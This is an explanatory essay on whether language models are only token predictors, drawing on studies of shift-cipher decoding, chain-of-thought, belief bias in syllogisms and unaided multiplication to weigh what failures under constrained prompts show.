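# What the limits of language models under constrained prompts show about token prediction

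## The claim, and what a constrained prompt takes away

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and they write whole answers by repeating that prediction one token at a time. Some people conclude that a language model is only a token predictor, and they point to simple tasks that models get wrong. Others accept the description but deny that it settles what a model can do.

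Both sides can cite evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician L. Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. Kingsbury (2026), in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, compares language models to a phone's autocomplete and observes that they produce multivariable calculus but stumble on simple word problems.

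Many of the failures cited in this dispute come from constrained prompts, which remove something the model could otherwise use, such as written working, tools or a long answer. What a constraint removes depends on how the model generates text.

### How a language model produces text

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. A separate program called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list before the model receives it. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) gives the example "I've never tickled an echidna!", which the tokeniser splits into ten tokens. "Tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na". Each token has an index number, so the model receives "echidna" as three numbers rather than seven letters.

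The model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, includes a small example that shows only the most likely tokens.

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all 0.44, the 0.33, your 0.15, that 0.08 |
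| So long and thanks for all | the 0.77, your 0.17, our 0.04, of 0.02 |

The surrounding software uses the probabilities in the first row to pick a token. It can sample, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about 8 times. It can also take the most probable token every time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. If it picks "all", it appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, which gives the second row. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77 because the context has changed. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

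The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the steps. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

p(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this basic loop goes back to change an earlier token. If the model has started down a wrong path, any correction has to come as further text.

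A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, sends the lists through a stack of layers that update them using the other tokens, and converts the result into probabilities. Generating a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes in sequence. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do between one token and the next. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites a theoretical result that transformers, the usual design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass.

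### Pretraining, post-training and written reasoning

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The network starts with random settings and nearly uniform guesses. Training then repeatedly adjusts the settings to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The training objective, which these adjustments are meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large amount of text. In the example above, the error is −ln 0.44, about 0.8, if the real next word was "all", and about 2.5 if it was "that".

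It is less obvious what a network learns this way than what the objective is. Jurafsky and Martin list "The square root of 4 is" among the texts a model might have to complete. A network can complete it correctly because it has learned some arithmetic or because it has seen the sentence before, and the objective rewards both equally. Much of the dispute over token prediction is about which of the two happened in a given case.

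Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text whether or not the text is a question. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small and now very old base model. It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history.

Post-training teaches such a model to respond to requests, in three stages. In the instruction stage, the model still learns by predicting tokens, but only those of the response. In the preference stage, training raises the probability of responses that human or automated judges preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. The last stage rewards correct responses to problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics. A post-trained model still outputs a next-token distribution, but the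 probabilities no longer estimate how a page on the internet would continue.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, consists of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) explains that each reasoning token joins the token history, which later forward passes take as input. The model therefore gets more passes before it answers and can keep partial results in the text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the practice to a prompting trick from 2022. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked.

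Models answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning, and even researchers who doubt that this is really reasoning accept that it helps. But the written steps may not be a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

### The kinds of constraint

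The simplest constraint is a ban on written working. For example, a user might ask for only the product of two long numbers. The model must then produce the first token of the answer in one forward pass, without writing any intermediate results. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails to solve a problem in their head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

A demand for a short answer is a related but separate constraint. A model may reason at length before giving a one-word reply, but it can't qualify that reply or correct it partway through. A cap on length also matters when the right answer is long, such as the solution to a puzzle that takes thousands of moves. Such limits can also come from outside the prompt. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, points out that ChatGPT has offered a choice between an "instant" setting and one that thinks for longer, so two people can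 ask what looks like the same product the same question and get different amounts of reasoning.

Forbidding tools removes help from outside the network. Ordinarily, a model can request a search or a calculation by writing in a set format. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Lin (2026) reports in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that GeneGPT, a system that connected an early OpenAI model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored from 0.00 to 0.44. That result is old, and the task mostly involves looking things up.

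Liu reports more recent comparisons. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof through its ordinary web interface. GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a system in which one copy of the model writes proofs and another checks them, proved the result in 44 minutes with a small citation error. But the web interface can also search and run code, so this gap is better evidence about the effect of organised checking than about the effect of tools.

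A rare variant keeps the structure of a task but puts it in a form that seldom appears in training text. Lewis and Mitchell, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, did this with letter-string analogies, in which the solver works out how one string of letters changed and applies the same change to another. They reshuffled the alphabet and found that models did markedly worse. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues applied the same idea to ciphers. These variants leave the model all its working space and remove only familiarity. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that many researchers read such failures as a sign of memorised patterns. This reading can be challenged even in the alphabet case. The team behind the original analogy tests replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without running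 code.

The last constraint is that nothing is stored between turns. Lin distinguishes three places where a chat system can hold information: the network's weights, which stay fixed during use; the current context; and external stores such as user profiles or saved notes. Kingsbury explains that a chatbot can refer back to something from an hour ago because the software feeds in the entire chat history again at every turn. Without external stores, the model has only its weights and the chat history. If a user asks the model to think of a number without revealing it, the visible conversation contains no record of the choice.

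### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system is able to do, its competence, from what it does in a given test, its performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf restate them to apply to machines without assuming anything about minds. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

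Researchers have mostly applied the first half of this lesson to language models, and with reason, since a benchmark question may have been in the training text or a superficial cue may give the answer away. Millière and Buckner mention models that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, so success on the familiar wording would have shown very little.

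Failures can mislead just as badly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an idea from child psychology, where a child may fail a test because it demands an extra skill unrelated to the ability in question. For example, an experimenter can test grammar by asking a model to reply 1 or 2 to say which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives the better result, because the question also tests whether the model can make explicit judgements about grammar.

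Comparisons with people can go wrong in a similar way. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, as Millière and Rathkopf recount.

Anyone determined to defend a model can also blame every failure on some obstacle, because "ideal conditions" is a vague phrase. A claim of hidden competence is credible when someone identifies the obstacle and the model succeeds once it is removed, provided that removing it doesn't give away the answer. A constraint is not necessarily a flaw in a test. If the question is what a model can do in one forward pass, the test should ban written working, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a judgment of the model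 in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a model has a capacity.

### The argument in three steps

The argument from constrained prompts to the nature of language models seldom appears in full. Written out, it runs:

1. The model fails under the constraint.
2. A token predictor would fail in that way.
3. So the model is only a token predictor.

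People often state only one step of the argument and leave the rest to the reader. When chatbots advised users to walk to a car wash, Hay explained the mistake by saying that "LLMs are next token prediction models" and can go wrong on an unfamiliar kind of question. That is step two, and he did not go on to step three. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey of other training methods, goes further and treats many failures as "not incidental but symptomatic of deeper structural problems" with next-token prediction. The conclusion is common in the press, sometimes under the label "stochastic parrot". Piper quotes Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who wrote in 2025 that these systems produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses".

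The word "only" first appears in step three. That step does not follow logically, because some other kind of system might fail in the same way. The argument is better read as a claim about the best explanation, which is that token prediction accounts for the failure and nothing more needs to be assumed.

Critics have three main replies. The first is that the failure has another cause, such as the tokeniser or the rule for picking tokens. Boman adds that a failure alone does not show that the design is incapable. The second is that the failure disappears without the constraint, as Millière and Rathkopf report for models given more room for written reasoning. The third, made by Lin and Scott Alexander, is that the description is true but does not settle what a model can do. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the description confuses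 the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

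## Decoding a rare cipher

The claim that a language model fails because it is a token predictor is stronger when someone works out in advance which tasks should be hard for a token predictor and then tests them, since it is easy to explain a failure this way afterwards. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this with a simple cipher and ten other tasks. It makes the strongest case for inferring what language models are from their limits, although it does not claim that they are only token predictors.

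### Predictions from the training problem

McCoy, Yao and colleagues ask what problem a system developed to solve, and derive its likely strengths and weaknesses from the answer. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of their study, gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference.

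The same reasoning applies when a system is used for a task it did not develop to do. The human spine, for example, descends from that of four-legged animals, and people who walk upright get back pain. A language model's original task is to predict the next word of internet text, using whatever a neural network can compute. McCoy and colleagues expected that history to affect even tasks that look nothing like prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves without specifying its inner mechanism.

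The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Decoding involves no guesswork because each coded letter has exactly one original, and the same procedure works for all 25 shifts. It should therefore make no difference whether the hidden sentence is a likely one.

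McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that it would make a difference to a language model. The model has to find the most probable output given the input, and the rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability of this coded message if the output is the right decoding. The prior, P(output), is the probability of the output sentence regardless of the message. A perfect decoder assigns zero likelihood to every wrong sentence, so the prior has no effect. But a network that has learned from examples will seldom assign them exactly zero, so the prior can affect which sentence is most probable.

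One of the test messages decodes to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 answered with "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter.

It takes little uncertainty for this to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "changed" is 200 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and that the model assigns the coded message a likelihood of 0.99 if the word is "chanted" and 0.01 if it is "changed". Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for "chanted", the correct word, and 0.01 × 200 = 2 for "changed". The model then gives "changed" a probability of 2 ÷ 2.99, or 67%, even though "chanted" fits the letters 99 times better. If the message had said "changed", the same uncertainty would have been harmless, because the products would have been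 198 for "changed" and 0.01 for "chanted".

| Likelihood assigned to the wrong word | Chance of a right answer if the word is "chanted" | Chance of a right answer if the word is "changed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 4% | over 99.9% |

With these numbers, a model that always takes the more probable word goes wrong on "chanted" once the uncertainty passes about 0.5%.

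This explanation doesn't require the network to multiply two numbers anywhere. Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including those of a flawless decoder. The explanation depends on the assumption that the network's knowledge of the cipher is imprecise, and the degree of imprecision can only be measured by experiment.

Three predictions follow. Models should decode likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. They should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because a few training examples give only a rough estimate of the likelihood. Unlikely inputs should sometimes cause errors too, but less often, since networks usually handle new inputs that resemble their training data. If a model has learned almost nothing about how to decode a message, the likelihood is about the same for every sentence, so its answer should be fluent text unrelated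 to the message.

### The experiments

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, all now old models. The 11 tasks included decoding ciphers, translating into Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, counting, sorting and multiplying. The prompts described the task and gave an example but did not ask the models to show their working, and the temperature was zero.

For the sentence tasks, the likely sentences came from a news service. The team made less likely sentences by using another model to swap in improbable words, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make the least likely ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is likely, while "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is unlikely. The probabilities came from GPT-2.

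GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. Other tasks showed a similar gap. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely sentences and 2% for unlikely ones. Across five such tasks, the effect was statistically significant for every model except in two cases: Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, and Claude 3 formed likely and unlikely acronyms about equally well.

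The "chanted" test is better evidence than the shuffled sentences, which might be harder for reasons unrelated to the prior. The team replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a grammatical but improbable one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. The Bayesian argument predicts errors in this direction, and a general difficulty with odd sentences would not explain them.

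Task frequency mattered even more. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and many tutorials still do. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these three shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22. Rot-13 is over 100 times as common online as rot-12, although decoding it is no simpler. In one example from the preprint, GPT-4 perfectly decoded this sentence from rot-13: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was in rot-12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." At a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If the argument is right, a model with almost no grasp of the cipher should give fluent but irrelevant answers like these.

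Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general decoding procedure than GPT-4 had, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. All five models were better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, and at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Three of the five did much better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When the models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are the numbers that occur most often in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more closely with a number's frequency in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70).

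The prediction about inputs was also correct. Unlikely inputs had little effect on most tasks but a large effect when models had to give a public figure's date of birth. No procedure can work out that date from a name, so a model can only give it if the training text contained it.

The tokeniser does not seem to explain the gap in performance between likely and unlikely sentences, though it is a plausible cause of errors in any task about letters, including letter counting. The team gave the models a spelling test and found that they reliably encode how their tokens are spelled. The gap also appears when the models reverse a list or move an article, tasks that involve whole words.

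### With written working

With the plain prompts, each model had to decode the text without writing out its steps. If this caused the failures, written reasoning should remove them. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on single seven-letter words. They chose words that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into exactly two tokens, so that differences in tokenisation could not explain the results. The words ranged from the most likely, such as "mariner", to the least likely, such as "xcbrouw", and the researchers encoded them with all 25 shifts.

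Without showing its work, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time, average accuracy rose to 32%. The researchers then gave it the same task with numbers in place of letters, and it scored almost perfectly. Evidently GPT-4 could carry out the decoding steps, but something about the letter version lowered its accuracy.

The researchers compared GPT-4's results with the patterns that different strategies would produce. A system that followed the rule perfectly would score 100% at every shift. One that had memorised common ciphers would do well only on those. One that followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes would do worse as the shift grew. GPT-4's results combined several of these patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, since a decoder can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward. Accuracy also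 jumped at 13, which should be the hardest shift because it takes 13 steps to undo in either direction, but is the most common online. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the decoded word was a likely one. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely.

The written steps show where the prior affects the answer. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model may write STAY because it is a word. This substitution can produce the right answer from faulty steps or the wrong answer from correct ones. Each row of the table gives the researchers' counts for 100 words.

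| Cipher and type of word | Wrong steps, right final answer | Right steps, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, likely words | 34 of 74 | 7 of 26 |
| Shift of 4, unlikely words | 1 of 79 | 14 of 21 |
| Shift of 13, likely words | 55 of 84 | 1 of 16 |
| Shift of 13, unlikely words | 19 of 84 | 9 of 16 |

With unlikely words and a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote down all the right letters 21 times but gave a different word as its answer in 14 of those cases. A lack of working space does not easily explain these errors, because GPT-4 had already written the correct answer. The cases at a shift of 13 where it gave the right answer despite mistakes in its steps also point to memory. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could decode a rot-13 message without relying on its own steps, but could not do this for a shift of 4.

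Writing out the steps still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work through each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell back to about what it was with no working. They conclude that written reasoning in these models was partly memorisation and partly "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Unlike GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 was trained to reason in writing, so it had a training objective besides next-token prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1 on part of the original test set. It did far better than GPT-4 on shift ciphers, but it still decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and only 47% of the least likely.

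The effect of task frequency nearly vanished on the original tests, where o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of each task. Because many of those scores were close to 100%, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When they had o1 sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With less likely sentences, it also did better on rot-13 than on rot-12.

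The researchers could not read o1's hidden reasoning, but they could see how many tokens it took. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 used more tokens for unlikely sentences. On acronyms it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second. The token counts are weaker evidence about the nature of the system than the errors are, because a careful person would also take longer over an unfamiliar task, and that would not show that the person was only predicting words.

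### What the authors claim

McCoy and colleagues describe language models as "statistical next-word prediction systems", but they infer from their experiments only that some tasks are harder for these models than others. They state that they are not claiming the tasks are impossible, which is why they settled for plain prompts. They would have needed the best prompts available to show impossibility, but a comparison requires only the same prompt on both sides. They also report informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

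The study supports the first two steps of the argument from constrained prompts. The models failed, and they failed in ways that the authors had derived from next-word prediction. The third step needs token prediction to be a complete account of the models, and the authors themselves raise an objection to this. They write that sensitivity to the probability of text would likely arise in any system that models how text is distributed, and sensitivity to the frequency of a task in any system that learns statistically. On this view, a model trained to fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence should also tend to write "changed" for "chanted". If so, the errors are evidence that a system learned from the statistics of text, which is true of many systems besides next-token predictors.

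Later work shows that dependence on word statistics is not specific to transformers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers with two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models assigned to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. All three kinds of network also went through similar phases in training. But every network in the comparison learned by predicting the next word, so the study can't separate the effect of that objective from the effects of others. The test words also came from ordinary sentences, where simple statistics predict much of what comes next, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters,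 which is small by current standards.

The original study left out post-training because pretraining is much longer. The o1 results suggest that post-training matters a good deal, since rewarding correct reasoning nearly eliminated one of the two main effects.

### People and believable conclusions

If errors that lean towards the probable answer show that a system is only a predictor, then people are only predictors too. Psychologists have known for decades that people reason better when the right conclusion is also believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same newly written problems.

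Some of the problems were syllogisms, in which two statements are meant to prove a third. From "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays", it does not follow that some students write essays, but people often say it does. They are much less likely to accept the same bad argument when it concludes that some students are professors. In an older experiment that the researchers cite, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In the new comparison, people and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. On average, the models also gave their top answer a larger margin on problems that people answered faster.

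The researchers also used the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The rule may be abstract, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", or familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Both versions have the same logic, but earlier studies found that people do far better with the drinking rule. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules, and on this task they were generally more accurate than the people.

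Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. Models may have copied human mistakes from text people wrote, or people and models may both have learned to rely on what is usually true because it usually helps. If the models merely copied the mistakes, we can infer little from the resemblance about whether people and models work alike. If both learned the same useful shortcut, using it doesn't show that a system is a token predictor.

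The comparison is also limited on the cipher side because McCoy and colleagues tested no people. They suspect that people depend less on probability than models do, because a person can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one procedure to any shift. That is plausible for someone with a pencil and a written-out alphabet. But believability differs from textual probability, and a fair comparison would require people to decode rot-12 and rot-13 under the same conditions as the models.

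Newer work still finds that models are biased towards believable conclusions. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning frequently inherits the bias of direct answers, even when models are instructed to ignore plausibility. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning therefore sometimes helps, but sometimes it just justifies the believable answer.

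*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models handle syllogisms with a three-stage circuit, a group of components that together link the premises. Other components, which encode beliefs about the world, interfere with this circuit. If this is right, a model can carry out the logical steps and still give a biased answer, much as GPT-4 wrote down the right letters and then gave the wrong word.

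### Whether the effect persists

Recent models are still biased towards likely text, but most of the evidence comes from tasks other than ciphers. The latest direct rerun of the original tests appears to be from October 2024, on o1, and several generations of models have come out since.

McCoy and colleagues had to infer the prior from errors, but Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) set out to measure it directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string contains no evidence for one shift over another, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

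For each string, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the 26 possible answers and converted them to logarithms of ratios, relative to one reference shift. Their equation for string i is

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise,

where yᵢ is the recorded set of log-ratios, u is the model's standing preference, and δᵢ is the evidence in that particular string. With random strings δᵢ is zero, so the estimate of u is close to an average of the recorded values, pulled slightly towards no preference at all. The researchers first checked that the method could recover a preference they had planted in artificial data.

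All three models the researchers tested clearly favoured some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more evenly and gave more of it to large shifts. The result is consistent with models having a prior over shifts before they have any evidence about the cipher. Such a prior bears on the rare-task effect, not on the preference for likely sentences. A general bias toward certain numbers, unrelated to ciphers, could also produce this pattern. The models are also small, with one to four billion parameters. The researchers use the prior to summarise behaviour, and do not assume that models work by Bayesian inference or claim that a network stores the prior anywhere.

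The old cipher failures have largely disappeared, at least in terms of accuracy, when models can reason in writing. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused Prabhakar's task with all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44%, GPT-4o 80% and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, 98% at its highest setting. A model of that kind can evidently now handle rare shifts. But the test used only the most likely group of words, so it can't show whether models still do better when the answer is likely than when it is unlikely.

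Less systematic tests have the same gap. In April 2026, the programmer Al Sweigart gave several chatbots a message in rot-13 (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all decoded it, and DeepSeek's visible reasoning went through the message letter by letter. But the message was an ordinary sentence in the most common shift, which even GPT-4 could often decode. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) included rarer ciphers, and models struggled with the Bacon cipher, which disguises text as patterns of two symbols. That cipher is rare in training text, but it also uses nearly eight times as many tokens per message, so rarity may not be why the models struggled.

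The best recent evidence comes from tests of reading text in images. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, showed models 781 pictures of signs and labels, each with one misspelled word in a setting that suggested the correct spelling. One sign beside a dolphin reads "dolphiin". The prompt asked only for the marked text. All 15 models sometimes returned the correct spelling instead, at rates from 8% to 59%. The rate was 9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 19% for GPT-5.5.

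The experiment varied both factors in the Bayesian argument. Blurring the word weakens the evidence from the letters, and GPT-5.5's rate of correcting it to the expected word rose from 19% to 40%. Greying out the rest of the picture removes the reason to expect a particular word, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 12% to under 3%. The researchers chose the pictures to provoke mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday reading, but both changes fit the argument.

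Similar corrections appear in much more specialised systems. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) studied programs that read text in photographs and found that their mistakes on rare letter sequences were mostly corrections towards familiar strings. The study traced these mistakes to the decoder, which writes out the text one piece at a time. This supports the link McCoy and colleagues drew between predicting text in sequence and favouring likely text.

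Extra reasoning did not reliably help with the misspelled signs. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the 8-billion-parameter version that reasons in writing corrected 38% of the words, while the version that answers directly corrected 19%. The difference was similar for the 32-billion-parameter versions and almost zero for the largest. In one case, the smaller reasoning model repeated the printed word "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it, and answered "usher".

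## Multiplying without written working

GPT-4 made some of its cipher errors after it had written out the right letters, so a lack of working space does not explain those errors. Multiplication tests working space more directly. Most people could not work out 4,738 × 6,529 without paper, and a language model that is forbidden to show any working has to do the same. If it gets the answer wrong, the network may have run out of steps, or its training may never have taught it a method that fits into the steps it has. A wrong answer alone therefore does not show that the model only knows what products tend to look like.

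### Steps in sequence

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits sequential steps much more than parallel work. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A network with 80 layers therefore has 80 rounds of computation before it outputs probabilities for the next token, whether the question is 2 × 3 or the product of two twenty-digit numbers.

In some calculations, each step needs the result of the step before. If such a calculation has more steps than the network has layers, the network can only guess unless it has a shortcut that does several steps at once.

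Multiplication looks like such a calculation when people do it by hand. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the method as a formula. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 4,738 has a₀ = 8, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 7 and a₃ = 4. The digits of 6,529 are b₀ to b₃ in the same way. Then, for each column k of the answer:

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

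cₖ = the last digit of sₖ + rₖ₋₁

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) ÷ 10, rounded down

Here cₖ is the digit of the answer and rₖ is the carry into the next column. The first column has no incoming carry.

| Column | Partial products | Sum | With incoming carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8×9 | 72 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 8×2, 3×9 | 43 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8×5, 3×2, 7×9 | 109 | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 8×6, 3×5, 7×2, 4×9 | 113 | 124 | 4 | 12 |
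| 4 | 3×6, 7×5, 4×2 | 61 | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 7×6, 4×5 | 62 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×6 | 24 | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The last carry becomes the first digit, so the answer is 30,934,402. The table has 16 partial products and seven carries. Working one step at a time takes 16 multiplications and 15 additions.

Some digits of the answer are much harder to work out than others. The last digit needs only 8 × 9. The digit in column 3 needs four products, which together use all eight digits of the question, plus a carry that depends on the three columns before it. A model normally writes a number from left to right, so it has to produce the leading 3 first, although someone working by hand would find that digit last. A rough estimate usually gives the leading digit, but it may not be enough here because the final column comes to exactly 30. If the carry into that column had been 5 instead of 6, the answer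 would have begun with 29.

### Failures, and a network that learned

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a well-known example of this weakness. Bai and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B, a large open model, failed to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes similar findings from 2023, in which accuracy dropped quickly as the numbers got longer and involved more carries. A small change to the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

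Those models are long out of date, but a correct answer from a newer chatbot is not necessarily mental arithmetic. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using a tool.

To find out why training fails, Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on products of two four-digit numbers. A network that saw only questions and answers got less than 1% right. They trained another, two-layer network on examples that at first included the working. For 12 × 34, the working is 48, then 360, then the running sum of 408. In each round of training they removed a few more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. After this training, the network answered directly with 100% accuracy.

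Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the first network simply failed to learn it. Both networks were trained to predict tokens, so the objective alone does not explain the difference either. The format helped somewhat, because both networks wrote the answer from last digit to first, the order in which the carries arise, and each digit got its own forward pass.

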